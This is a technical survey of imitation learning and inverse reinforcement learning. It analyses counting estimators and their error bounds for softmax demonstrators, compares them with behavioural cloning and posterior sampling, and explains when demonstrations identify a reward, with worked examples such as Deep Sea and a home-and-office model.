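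This holds only once the observer has learned the right action in every reachable state. With limited data, the record may omit some rarely visited states, and a wrong guess in one of them can lead somewhere the demonstrator never went. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes how the resulting loss accumulates even when the demonstrator makes no errors. With |S| states and N recorded episodes, the chance of meeting a state with no recorded action can be about |S|/N at each step. By step t, the chance that the learner has strayed from the demonstrator's path is about |S|t/N, and if it cannot get back, it loses reward at every later step. The total loss over H steps is then of order |S|H²/N. A learner that knows where each action leads can do better by planning a way back to familiar states.

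Unvisited states matter more when the policy starts somewhere new. Kumar and colleagues point out that a change in starting states leaves gaps in the data even if the demonstrator acted perfectly. A robot that has only seen demonstrations from the left side of a room may have no record of what to do on the right. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) notes that training on demonstrations with incomplete coverage may produce an optimal policy, but does not guarantee how it will behave in unseen states.

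Disturbances, such as a gust of wind or another agent's actions, have a similar effect. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) considers an expert who coordinates several agents, any of whom might depart from the plan. To guarantee a good response to such departures without querying the expert, the paper assumes that the expert visits every state with positive probability. A softmax demonstrator with a finite β does this for every reachable state, but the probability can be very small, as the Deep Sea figures show.

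A new starting state or a single push does not change the value of any action, so the demonstrator's choices remain a good guide in states where enough of them were recorded. A lasting change in the dynamics, such as the failing rightward moves in the earlier Deep Sea example, can change which action is best even in states the demonstrator visited thousands of times. More demonstrations from the old environment cannot correct for this.

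## The counting estimator and its error bound

To recover a whole policy, an observer must use one set of demonstrations to find the best action in every reachable state at every step. Hao and colleagues prove that counting can do this, with a chance of error that shrinks exponentially as the number of recorded episodes grows. Their bound requires much more data and a more reliable demonstrator than counting needs.

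### The algorithm

Suppose the record holds L episodes of H steps each. For every state s and step h, the observer counts N_h(s), the number of episodes in which the demonstrator was in s at step h, and N_h(s,a), the number in which it chose action a there. Each step has its own tally because the best action in a state may change as the end of the episode approaches. The observer then fills in the policy one state and step at a time:

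1. If N_h(s) reaches a threshold, take the action with the largest N_h(s,a), breaking ties by a fixed order.
2. If N_h(s) falls short of the threshold, take a default action, which is the same everywhere.

The proof sets the threshold at pL/2, where p is the smallest probability with which the optimal policy visits any reachable state at a given step.

The estimator ignores the observations in a rarely visited state because Hao and colleagues aim to recover one particular optimal policy, which takes the default action in every unreachable state. To match that policy exactly, the observer must also work out which states are unreachable.

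Besides the minimum gap Δ, the proof assumes that in every environment the observer considers possible, the optimal policy visits every reachable state with probability at least p. The observer has to know p to set the threshold, but does not have to know Δ or β. The proof does require β to be large:

β ≥ [log 3 − log p + log(H − 1) + log(A − 1)] / Δ.

This is a rearrangement of the requirement (H − 1)κ ≤ p/3, where κ = (A − 1) exp(−βΔ) as before. The left side is an upper bound on the probability of any error before the last step.

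The condition can require a very large β. In Deep Sea, the smallest gap is 0.01 and the smallest visit probability is about 0.043, for an agent whose ninth move is the first to fail. The required β is about 644 (own calculation, like all the worked figures in this section). The theorem therefore does not cover the demonstrators with β of 1, 5 and 10 in Hao and colleagues' Deep Sea experiments.

### Three ways to fail

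The results of the previous section imply that, under the condition on β, the demonstrator visits each reachable state with probability at least 2p/3 and each unreachable state with probability at most p/3. The threshold of p/2 is halfway between these two bounds.

The estimate can then differ from the target in three ways.

First, the demonstrator may visit a reachable state too rarely, so the observer wrongly assigns it the default action. This requires the share of episodes that visit the state to fall at least p/6 below its expected value. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most exp(−2L(p/6)²) = exp(−Lp²/18).

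Second, the demonstrator may visit an unreachable state so often that its tally reaches the threshold. The observer then takes the most frequent action there instead of the default. This error requires a deviation of p/6 in the other direction, and its probability has the same bound.

Third, a reachable state may pass the threshold while a wrong action has the highest count. The condition on β keeps the error rate at or below one third, so the earlier bound of exp(−n/18) applies to a state with n visits. When n ≥ pL/2, this bound is at most exp(−pL/36).

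A reachable state can fail in the first or third way, and an unreachable one only in the second. With S states and H steps there are SH combinations at most, and adding up their risks gives

P(estimate ≠ target) ≤ SH [exp(−Lp²/18) + exp(−Lp/36)].

### Why the bound asks for so many episodes

With ten states, ten steps, two actions, p = 0.1, Δ = 1 and an observer who accepts a 5 per cent chance of error, the required β is log 270, or about 5.6. The demonstrator then errs with probability at most 1/271 on each choice, and the bound requires about 13,700 episodes.

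The demonstrator is almost always right, so a handful of visits to a state would reveal the best action there, yet after 13,700 episodes the observer expects at least 913 visits to each reachable state. Nearly all of the permitted 5 per cent error probability comes from the first exponential, which concerns visit counts, while the second contributes about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. The observer needs almost all of the data to distinguish states visited in 6.7 per cent of episodes from states visited in 3.3 per cent.

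A more direct argument does without the threshold. After n visits to a state, the chance of a wrong pick is at most (A − 1)r^n, where r = 1 − (√p1 − √p2)² is the single-state factor derived earlier. The number of visits is itself random. Each episode visits the state at that step with probability q, so it multiplies the bound by r with probability q and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Averaging over L independent episodes gives

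P(wrong pick in s at step h) ≤ (A − 1) [1 − q(√p1 − √p2)²]^L.

This joint bound covers the case where the demonstrator visits the state too rarely or never, and the case where the tally is misleading by chance. In the example, q is at least 0.0967 and (√p1 − √p2)² is about 0.879. Summed over all 100 combinations of state and step, the bound falls below 5 per cent after 86 episodes.

The following table shows where the saving comes from. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

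| Argument | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Published bound | 13,700 |
| Replace Hoeffding's inequality with a bound suited to rare events | 3,240 |
| Drop the threshold and average over the number of visits | 1,450 |
| Use the demonstrator's real error rate instead of one third | 86 |

Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it allows for as much random variation as a fair coin produces, while the count of a rare event varies much less. This is also why the published bound contains p² where the joint bound contains q. If the rarest reachable state had a visit probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, with β raised to the new minimum of 7.9, the published bound would require 1.37 million episodes and the joint bound about 790.

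The figure of 86 episodes cannot be improved much. If the optimal policy is equally likely to visit each of the ten states at every step, an observer who tosses a coin in every unseen state needs about 66 episodes to reduce the chance of error to 5 per cent, even if every recorded choice is correct.

### What the large β is for

The published proof uses a large β to make reachable states visibly more common than unreachable ones, and to give the best action a probability of at least two thirds in each state. The first purpose adds the log(H − 1) and log p terms to the condition. The second alone would require only β ≥ log(2(A − 1))/Δ, which is 0.69 in the example, so almost all of the required 5.6 is needed to separate reachable from unreachable states.

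An observer who only wants to earn as much reward as the optimal policy doesn't need to know the best action in unreachable states, because errors there don't reduce reward. The observer also doesn't need to know β, because the best action is the most likely choice at every positive β. The joint bound relies only on these two facts, and it shrinks to zero as L grows whenever β and the gap are positive.

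| β | Episodes by the joint bound | Episodes by the published bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 million | no guarantee |
| 0.5 | 178,000 | no guarantee |
| 1 | 11,300 | no guarantee |
| 2 | 673 | no guarantee |
| 5.6 | 86 | 13,700 |
| 20 | 73 | 13,700 |

These figures use the same example, with the lowest possible visit probability for every state. At β = 1 the demonstrator may err on 27 per cent of its choices, yet the joint bound requires fewer episodes than the published bound does for a demonstrator who errs once in 271 choices. Because β does not appear in the published bound, competence beyond the minimum does not reduce the number of episodes it requires. But at β = 0.1 identification is of little practical help, because few observers will have 20 million episodes.

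Even recovering the exact target, including the default actions, does not require a large β, because an observer can trace the reachable states instead of inferring them from how often they appear. The observer starts with the initial states in the record, takes the most frequent action in each, and lists the states to which that action led, then repeats the procedure from the listed states, one step at a time. If the chosen actions are right, every state on the list is reachable, because optimal actions can lead to it. A reachable state is missing only if no episode reached it by optimal actions alone, which has probability at most (1 − q)^L. Adding this risk to the joint bound raises the requirement at β = 5.6 from 86 episodes to 89 (own derivation).

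### The bound for one long run

Tang and colleagues prove a similar result for a single unbroken run of N steps. Their assumptions rule out unreachable states, so the observer can do without a threshold. The estimator takes the most frequent action in each state over the whole run. Its error satisfies

P(estimate ≠ optimal policy) ≤ S(1 + 1.06N) exp(−cN),

provided that β ≥ log(2(A − 1))/Δ. This is the majority condition on its own, without p or H.

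The 1 in the bracket covers the risk that the demonstrator visits some state too few times. The term 1.06N covers the risk of a misleading tally. It is there because, in a long run, a choice can affect how soon the demonstrator returns to the same state. For instance, if a wrong action leads straight back to that state, a run with many visits to it is likely to contain many wrong actions. The choices therefore cannot be treated as independent draws once the total number of visits is known. Separate episodes avoid this problem because the demonstrator is in a given state at a given step at most once per episode, so its choice there cannot affect whether that visit took place.

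Tang and colleagues handle this by considering the first n visits to a state for every possible n, from the guaranteed minimum K up to N. The bound of exp(−n/18) holds for each fixed n. Summing over the possible values of n gives a factor of at most N, and rounding K down to a whole number adds a factor of e^(1/18), or about 1.06. The factor N is avoidable because the terms form a geometric series, and summing it exactly would replace 1.06N with a constant of about 20.

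The constant c hides most of the difficulty. Recall that δ is the minimum chance that a suitable policy gets from one state to another within S steps, and that π_min is the smallest probability the demonstrator can give to any action. When δ × π_min^S is small, the published formula for c simplifies to approximately

c ≈ δ × π_min^S / (50S).

With five states, two actions, δ = 1 and a value difference of 1 between the actions in every state, the theorem guarantees at most a 5 per cent chance of error after about 3.5 million steps at β = 1 and 30 billion at β = 3. Like the waiting times in the previous section, this number grows as the demonstrator improves. The single-state bound requires only 39 visits per state at β = 1 for the same overall error, or about 200 steps if the demonstrator spends equal time in all five states. The theorem establishes that the error falls exponentially, but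 its constant isn't useful for deciding how much data to collect.

### How cloning differs

Behavioural cloning uses the same counts when the problem is small enough for a table. Its usual training objective maximises the probability of the recorded choices, which sets the probability of action a in state s at step h to N_h(s,a)/N_h(s). The cloned policy samples its actions from these frequencies and so reproduces the demonstrator's errors, while the counting estimator always chooses the most frequent action.

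This explains a standard criticism of cloning, that the learned policy can only be as good as the demonstrator. *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021), which trains an agent to play a video game from recordings, lists this among the method's drawbacks. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) likewise predicts that a policy cloned from imperfect demonstrations will keep making the same share of suboptimal choices. In the ten-step example at β = 1, with a gap of exactly 1 everywhere, a perfect clone gets all ten actions right in only 4 per cent of episodes. Taking the clone's most probable action at each step would turn it into the counting estimator.

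Cloning does have an advantage when the assumption about errors is wrong. If the demonstrator chooses the best action 40 per cent of the time and one particular worse action the other 60 per cent, a clone still chooses the best action 40 per cent of the time, while the counting estimator always chooses the worse one.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study how hard it is to recover a clean policy from a noisy expert. In their model, the expert follows the clean policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. A softmax demonstrator fits this model, with the optimal policy as the clean one and η as its highest error rate. Ordinary cloning converges to the noisy expert's policy. A learner that knows η and the noise distribution can instead look for the clean policy whose noisy version best fits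 the recorded runs, but the number of runs needed can grow as (1 − η)^(−H). This growth becomes severe once η is well above 1/H, and they prove that in the worst case no method that uses only recordings can avoid it.

The counting estimator is no exception, because it has to wait for the demonstrator to reach the later steps of the optimal path.

A learner who can question the expert does not have to wait for demonstrations that reach the later states. In the online method of Sriraman and colleagues, the learner acts for itself and asks the noisy expert what it would do in each state it visits. In the 20-step chain from the previous section, the demonstrator who was right 60 per cent of the time needed 2.4 million runs on average to supply 149 choices at the last step. A learner who uses 149 answers to choose the action at one step, then takes that action to reach the next, needs at most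 about 3,000 runs over the 20 steps for the same error bound in each state.

When the learner does not know the noise, Sriraman and colleagues assume that the clean expert always takes one particular action and that the noise puts probability at most ρ on any action. The right action then has probability at least 1 − η, and each wrong action has probability at most ηρ. They also require η(1 + ρ) < 1, which guarantees that the right action is the most probable. Their algorithm for this case therefore takes the most probable action under its current estimate. They note that without some such condition, the noisy choices may not identify the clean policy.

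The first test of these ideas used a small language model that had to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write out the intermediate results. The expert went wrong with probability 0.2 at each token (a unit of text), and after its first error it wrote random tokens. The chance of 31 correct tokens in a row is about one in a thousand. Cloning learned nothing from over a million interactions with this expert, while both versions of the online method reached perfect accuracy. In a second test, on school mathematics problems, the teacher was a language model sampled at temperature 4, which has the same effect as dividing β by four. It answered no problems correctly, against 60 per cent at temperature 1. Only one version of the online method learned anything useful from this teacher. An expert's choices can therefore contain information about its preferences even if they never complete the task, but that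 information is not easy to extract.

### From the estimate to online learning

Hao and colleagues developed their estimator to analyse a learner that keeps learning after the demonstrations. The learner knows the rewards but not where each action leads. It starts with a prior probability distribution over possible environments and uses the demonstrations to update it by Bayes' theorem. Before each episode, it draws one environment at random from the updated distribution, then computes and follows the optimal policy for that environment. After the episode, it updates the distribution again using what it observed. This method is called posterior sampling, and the random draw makes the learner try policies that might still turn out to be best.

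The learner never computes the counting estimate, which is used only to show how much the learner must have learned from the demonstrations. Let ε be the probability that the learner's first policy differs from the optimal one. Hao and colleagues show that ε is at most twice the error probability of any estimator based on the same demonstrations. Given the demonstrations, the sampled environment and the true one have the same distribution, so the learner's first policy and the optimal policy do too. The estimate is fixed given the demonstrations, so each of these policies differs from it with the same probability. If the two policies differ from each other, at least one must differ from the estimate, so ε is at most the sum of the two equal probabilities.

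In the worked example, a 5 per cent error for the estimator therefore means that ε is at most 10 per cent. This step works for any estimator, so under the sharper analysis the learner also needs at most 89 episodes of demonstrations instead of 13,700.

The exact softmax rule matters here because the true and sampled environments have the same distribution only if the learner updates on the correct model of the demonstrator. The theorem assumes that the learner knows β and that the true environment is drawn from the learner's prior. The counting estimator does not require the exact softmax rule or either of these assumptions.

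The remaining question is how ε affects the learner's expected regret over T episodes. Hao and colleagues first show that the probability of following a wrong policy in any later episode is no higher than ε, because further data cannot make the learner less certain on average. The learner loses reward only in episodes where its policy is wrong. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the expected total by a product of two square roots. One contains the expected number of episodes with a wrong policy, which is at most εT. The other contains the squared errors in the learner's predictions, which shrink as it gains experience. The result is

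regret = O(√(ε H⁴ S² A T) × (1 + log T)),

where O hides a constant factor. Because of the square root, cutting this bound to a tenth requires an ε a hundred times smaller. Since ε falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations, that is less costly than it sounds. In the example it takes about 8,300 further episodes at the published rate, or 52 at the rate of the joint bound.

When there are few episodes, a cruder argument gives a tighter bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an episode can lose at most about H, so the total regret is at most about εHT. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound is the smaller of the two until εT exceeds H²S²A. In the example, with ε = 0.1, that happens after about 200,000 episodes.

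The approach grew out of work on bandits, which are decision problems with a single state. *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning* (Hao, Jain and colleagues, 2023) found that existing regret bounds for posterior sampling hardly reflected the value of demonstrations. Those bounds grow with the square root of K log K, where K is the number of actions. The logarithm measures uncertainty about which action is best, and only this part shrinks when demonstrations rule some actions out. Narrowing 1,000 candidates to 10 would improve such a bound by a factor of only 1.7. The paper's new bound improves by a factor of about 17, because it replaces K in both places with the expected size of a set that very probably contains the best action. This set consists of all the actions that appear at least once in the demonstrations, so the best action has to appear but does not have to be the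 most frequent.

For a single unbroken run, Tang and colleagues find a similar dependence on √ε, but part of the regret bound remains even when ε is zero, because a learner that follows the optimal policy from the start may still earn less than the long-run average for a while if it begins in a poor state. The learner must also choose how long to follow each sampled policy before drawing another. If these periods grow by one step each time, the bound contains a term proportional to εT, which eventually outgrows the square-root term. Tang and colleagues remove this term by letting the periods grow more slowly when ε is small, but the learner then needs to know an upper limit on ε in advance. When the demonstrations are uninformative and ε is close to 1, their bound is worse by a factor of √(SA) than an existing bound for learners without demonstrations.

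## How much of the softmax assumption is needed, and what the rest adds

The counting estimator relies on only one consequence of the softmax rule, that the best action is also the most probable. Inverse reinforcement learning usually relies on the whole formula to convert choice probabilities into values. Skalse and Abate analyze the case where the demonstrator does not follow that formula. They consider an observer with unlimited data, who knows the demonstrator's choice probabilities exactly and looks for a reward function under which a softmax demonstrator would have the same probabilities. How far this inferred reward agrees with the true one depends on how the demonstrator actually chooses.

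### Finding the best action takes only the right ranking

Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward is guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true reward if and only if, in every state, the demonstrator gives every action a positive probability and gives the highest probability to the optimal actions and no others.

The softmax rule gives higher probabilities to higher-value actions, so under the inferred reward the best actions in a state are the ones the demonstrator chooses most often. If these are also the best actions under the true reward, the two rewards have the same optimal actions. If the demonstrator most often chooses a suboptimal action in some state, the inferred reward makes that action optimal. The condition about positive probabilities is included because a softmax demonstrator gives every action some probability. Skalse and Abate expect that most algorithms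 would work without this condition, because the algorithms would treat an action that never occurs as improbable.

Recovering the optimal policy therefore does not require the exponential form. The conditions also hold for a demonstrator who takes the best action 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random among the rest, for one whose errors follow Thurstone's normal distribution, and for one whose β differs from state to state. An observer who only wants to act well in the recorded states gains nothing by inferring a reward first, because the optimal policy for the inferred reward takes the most frequent action in each state, just as the counting estimator does.

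Assuming a perfect demonstrator is much more fragile. Skalse and Abate show that an observer who makes that assumption loses the guarantee if the demonstrator is imperfect in any way.

### Ranking every policy takes the exact formula

When the optimal policy is unavailable, perhaps because a robot cannot carry it out, the observer has to choose between imperfect ones, so the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate prove that the softmax assumption guarantees this only if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, though the guarantee holds even if the observer has the wrong β.

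The three actions in the earlier example are worth 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. Suppose a demonstrator chooses them 60, 20 and 20 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes β = 5 infers that the second and third actions are each worth log(3)/5, or 0.22, less than the best one (own calculation, like the other worked figures in this section). The observer identifies the best action but infers that the other two are equally good, although one is worth 0.3 more.

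The demonstrator's β must also be the same in every state. Suppose a demonstrator is careful in state X, with β = 10 and a gap of 0.1, and careless in state Y, with β = 1 and a gap of 0.2. An observer who assumes β = 5 throughout infers gaps of 0.2 in X and 0.04 in Y. If every episode passes through both states, the observer will prefer a policy that errs in Y to one that errs in X, even though the policy that errs in X is better.

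### Mistakes carry the information about value

When the softmax rule holds, an observer who knows β can divide the log-odds of two actions by β to get the difference in their values. If β is unknown, the observer learns the differences only up to a common scale.

We can measure a gap only if the demonstrator makes mistakes. The table shows the number of choices needed in one state with two actions and a gap of 1.

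| β | Choices that bring the error bound for the better action below 5% | Choices that measure the gap with a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 510 |
| 2 | 9 | 240 |
| 5 | 4 | 600 |
| 10 | 4 | 22,000 |

As β grows, the better action becomes easier to identify, but beyond a certain point its advantage becomes harder to measure. At β = 10 the demonstrator chooses the worse action about once in 22,000 visits, so even from a long record we can infer little more than that the better action is better by a large margin.

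### Different rewards behind the same choices

Value differences within each state still do not determine the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain this by counting unknowns. With n states and k actions, a reward that depends on the state and action consists of nk numbers. The choice probabilities in each state add up to one, so each state supplies only k − 1 independent numbers, or n(k − 1) in total. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state.

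These free numbers are the optimal values of the states themselves. The observer can choose any value V(s) for each state, and the reward

r(s,a) = V(s) + (1/β) log[π(a|s) / max_b π(b|s)] − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

will reproduce the demonstrator's choices, where T(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Cao and colleagues prove a formula of this form for a demonstrator who also values randomness in its own choices. The version here adapts it to the softmax rule over Q*.

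*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) also lets the reward depend on the next state. It proves that two rewards produce the same softmax policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping, redistribution over next states, or both.

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose a person at home or at the office chooses at each step whether to stay or switch, with γ = 0.5. A "wage" reward gives 1 for every step that ends at the office. Setting Φ to 4 at the office and 0 at home turns this into a "bonus" reward, which gives 3 for going to the office, −1 for each further step there and −4 for leaving. Under either reward, the better action in each state has a discounted return exactly 1 higher than the other action, so a softmax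 demonstrator chooses each action with the same probability.

The additions cancel along any path. Arriving at the office adds γ × 4, and the next step subtracts 4, which the discount also reduces to γ × 4. Only the subtraction for the starting state remains, and it is the same for every policy. This holds however likely each path is, so the two rewards still agree if the dynamics change. They can disagree if the discount rate changes. At γ = 0.9, going to the office is still optimal under the wage reward, but under the bonus reward the continuing charges outweigh the initial payment and the person should stay at home.

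Redistribution changes the reward for individual outcomes of an action without changing their average. Suppose attempts to get from home to the office now succeed half the time. The wage reward gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A reward that gives −2 for a success and 3 for a failure has the same average, 0.5, so it leads to the same choices. But if every attempt began to succeed, this second reward would favour staying at home. Redistribution also allows any reward for an outcome that currently never happens.

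| Change to the reward | Softmax choices | Optimal policy if the dynamics change | Optimal policy if the discount rate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | same | same | may differ |
| Redistribution | same | may differ | same |
| Multiplication by a positive number | same only if β changes to match | same | same |

Skalse and Abate prove that these three changes, alone or combined, are also the only ones that preserve the ranking of all policies in a given environment. An error in β is therefore harmless, because it only rescales the inferred reward.

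Much of the literature, including the work of Cao and colleagues, lets rewards depend only on the state and action. The shaping term is then an average over next states, which depends on the dynamics, so a reward change that counts as shaping under one set of dynamics may not under another. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that this simpler form hides structure that appears when the reward can also depend on the next state.

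### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

An observer may also be wrong about the dynamics or the discount rate. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that either mistake removes the guarantee of correct optimal policies. They later showed that a nearly correct discount rate need not give a similar reward, although they had presumed in the 2023 paper that it would.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. They remove the parts of each reward due to shaping and redistribution, rescale what is left to a common length, and halve the distance between the results. The distance is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite order. If the observer's discount rate or dynamics are even slightly wrong, the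 inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one, a distance they describe as very large.

In the home-and-office example, setting Φ to 200 at the office turns the wage into a reward of 101 for going there, −99 for each further step there and −200 for leaving. At γ = 0.5, this transformed reward leads to the same choices as the wage. At γ = 0.51, it is equivalent to a reward of −1 for every step that ends at the office, which is the opposite of the wage. If the demonstrator works for the wage and has a discount rate of 0.51, an observer who assumes 0.5 could infer the transformed reward. Planning with that reward at the true discount rate would then keep the person at home.

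This is a worst case, since an algorithm that prefers small or simple rewards would choose the wage. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single pair of rewards is enough to break their guarantee, and that excluding such pairs in advance might restore it if the true reward remains a candidate. The mistake also cancels out if the observer plans in the same environment with the same wrong discount rate, because the resulting policy again takes the demonstrator's most frequent action.

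Small errors in the choice probabilities can be equally serious by this measure. Skalse and Abate prove that, for softmax and any other model in which choices vary continuously with the reward, two rewards can be almost as far apart as possible and still produce almost identical policies. For example, when the preference is weak, with a gap of 0.001 at β = 5, the demonstrator chooses the better action 50.1 per cent of the time. Reversing the preference would change this to 49.9 per cent, so a slight error in the observed frequencies could make one preference look like the other.

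Acting on the wrong preference would reduce the reward by only 0.001 in this case. The distance does not reflect this because it rescales both rewards to the same length. So the result matters more for learning what a person wants than for earning reward in the demonstration environment.

### Filling in states the demonstrator never visited

An observer who knows the reward and the dynamics can compute the optimal action even in states the demonstrator never entered. But the demonstrator's choices do not determine an unrestricted reward in those states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for the randomness-valuing demonstrators of Cao and colleagues, that rewards are identifiable only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes to events that never occur under the demonstrator's policy. The observer therefore needs an assumption that connects unvisited states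 to visited ones.

Suppose an observer knows everything about Deep Sea except the final bonus B and the penalty c for moving right. On the last step of a perfect descent, moving right is worth 0.9B − c more than moving left. At the start, the difference is 0.349B − 6.51c. If β is known, the choice frequencies in these two states give two equations with the solution B = 1 and c = 0.01. Because c is positive, the observer can conclude that left is best everywhere off course, even in cells that never appear in the record. The sign of c does not depend on β, so this conclusion holds even if β is unknown.

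This indirect route can need less data than direct observation. A demonstrator at β = 5 reaches the last on-course state in only 16 per cent of episodes, but the choices there and at the start are enough on their own to put the estimate of c two standard errors above zero after about 3,800 episodes. Counting choices in column 1 at depth 3 would take about 32,000 episodes to reach the same confidence for that cell alone.

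But the calculation depends heavily on the exact softmax formula. Under that formula, the demonstrator chooses right on 98.8 per cent of visits to the last on-course state. If the true figure were 97 per cent and nothing else changed, the same equations would give a slightly negative c. The observer would conclude that moving right earns a small reward and would go right everywhere off course. The counting estimator's result would not change, because the demonstrator would still choose right most often in both states.

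### Several environments or discount rates

Observing choices made with the same preferences under different conditions can remove much of the ambiguity. In the home-and-office example, the wage and bonus rewards lead to the same choices at γ = 0.5 but to opposite ones at γ = 0.9, so observing choices at both values distinguishes the two rewards.

Cao and colleagues show when this works in general. Each environment gives an equation for every state and action, whose unknowns are the states' optimal values. If two demonstrators have the same reward, setting their equations equal gives k equations per state but only two unknowns. When the environments or discount rates differ enough, the reward is determined up to an added constant, which remains unknown because adding the same amount to every reward changes no choices. Their proof concerns demonstrators who value randomness, but it also applies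 to softmax demonstrators with a known β, since only the known side of the equations changes.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test a computer can run. They arrange the transition probabilities and discount rates in a matrix with two columns per state. Two demonstrators are enough exactly when the matrix's rank (its number of linearly independent columns) is one less than its number of columns. All 100 of their randomly generated pairs of environments, each with 18 states and 5 actions, passed the test. So did a 100-state grid world in which the demonstrators differed in either movement noise or discount rate.

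A problem that passes the test may still need a large sample. Cao and colleagues warn that if the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the reward. With β = 1, about six choices at home are enough to distinguish the wage reward from the bonus reward at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.51, where the two rewards predict almost the same behaviour, distinguishing them takes about 12,500 choices.

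Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who can design the environments, such as an experimental psychologist who rearranges a maze to find out what motivates a mouse. They assume that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal and that rewards depend only on the state. If the observer can choose any dynamics, a logarithmic number of experiments is enough to recover any reward that is not constant, up to its scale and an added constant. The scale remains unknown because a perfect demonstrator's choices, unlike those of a softmax demonstrator with known β, do not reveal how strongly it prefers one action to another.

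The choice of environment can matter more than the amount of data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds that have the same reward features but different layouts. Feedback in the first world yields a reward that works in both. Even unlimited feedback in the second leaves an ambiguity in the reward that can cause failures in the first.

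Some ambiguity about the reward remains no matter how many demonstrators are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward is never identifiable if part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. A person's choices will not show that they enjoy sunshine if nothing they do affects the weather. Because the agent cannot affect that part of the state, the missing information may not matter for planning. In a 400-state grid world with changing wind, Rolland and colleagues found that demonstrators facing four wind patterns were enough to derive an optimal policy for a new pattern, although the reward was not identified.

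They found something similar in an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 required, but the inferred reward still gave the optimal policy for a third environment where productivity varied much more. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, capital and investment), the weights were fully identifiable.

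Cao and colleagues show that a reward that stays the same over time can be identified without a second environment if the first has a fixed end. In the home-and-office example, two steps are enough. The final choice in each state reveals the difference in immediate reward between staying and switching. The choice at home one step earlier also depends on the reward available next from each place, which links the rewards in the two states.

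### Demonstrators who are still learning

The results so far assume that the demonstrator knows the true values from the start. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what an observer can infer when the demonstrator is still learning them. This depends on what the observer can assume about how the demonstrator learns.

One can assume only that the demonstrator's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so that its average loss per step shrinks to zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as the demonstrator by copying the demonstrator's previous action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the demonstrator's regret is at most f(T), the observer loses at most 1 + f(T). With |S| states, an observer that copies the demonstrator's last action in each state loses at most |S| + f(T).

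The reward, however, may remain unknown. Suppose the demonstrator chooses the same action at every step. Its regret is zero whether that action is the only good one or all actions are equally good. Its behaviour is the same in both cases, so any method of estimating the reward must be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of them, and the total error over T steps grows in proportion to T.

Alternatively, we can assume that the demonstrator applies the softmax rule, with a known β, to estimates that converge to the true values. An observer can then count all the choices and convert their frequencies into values with the log-odds formula. Early choices reflect poor estimates, but they make up a shrinking share of the total. If the demonstrator's cumulative error grows as √T, the observer's grows as √(T log T), so the average error per step shrinks to zero. With several states, the total is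 larger by a factor of |S|, and errors in rarely visited states receive less weight.

This guarantee holds only after the demonstrator has tried every action, and its constant grows as the rarest action becomes less likely. With two actions, a gap of 1 and β = 5, the demonstrator chooses the worse action with probability 0.7 per cent, which multiplies the bound by about 150.

The paper leaves open whether an observer can predict the softmax policy itself equally well, with error measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It conjectures a total error of order β√(AT) for a single state with A actions, and of β√T times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions in general. It also leaves open how much reward an observer would lose by acting on such estimates. For a single state, the existing guarantee gives a partial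 answer, because choosing by values that are each wrong by at most e loses at most 2e. This bound has the same delay and large constant as the guarantee.

### Why a good fit does not confirm the rule

Some results depend on the exact softmax formula, but a good fit in a single environment is no evidence that the demonstrator follows it. Skalse and Abate point out that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is the softmax of some value function, and that every value function corresponds to some reward. The demonstrator who chooses three actions 60, 20 and 20 per cent of the time is not following the softmax rule for its true values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, but an observer who does not know those values can fit the choices perfectly with different ones. More data from the same environment would make the fitted values more precise without revealing the error.

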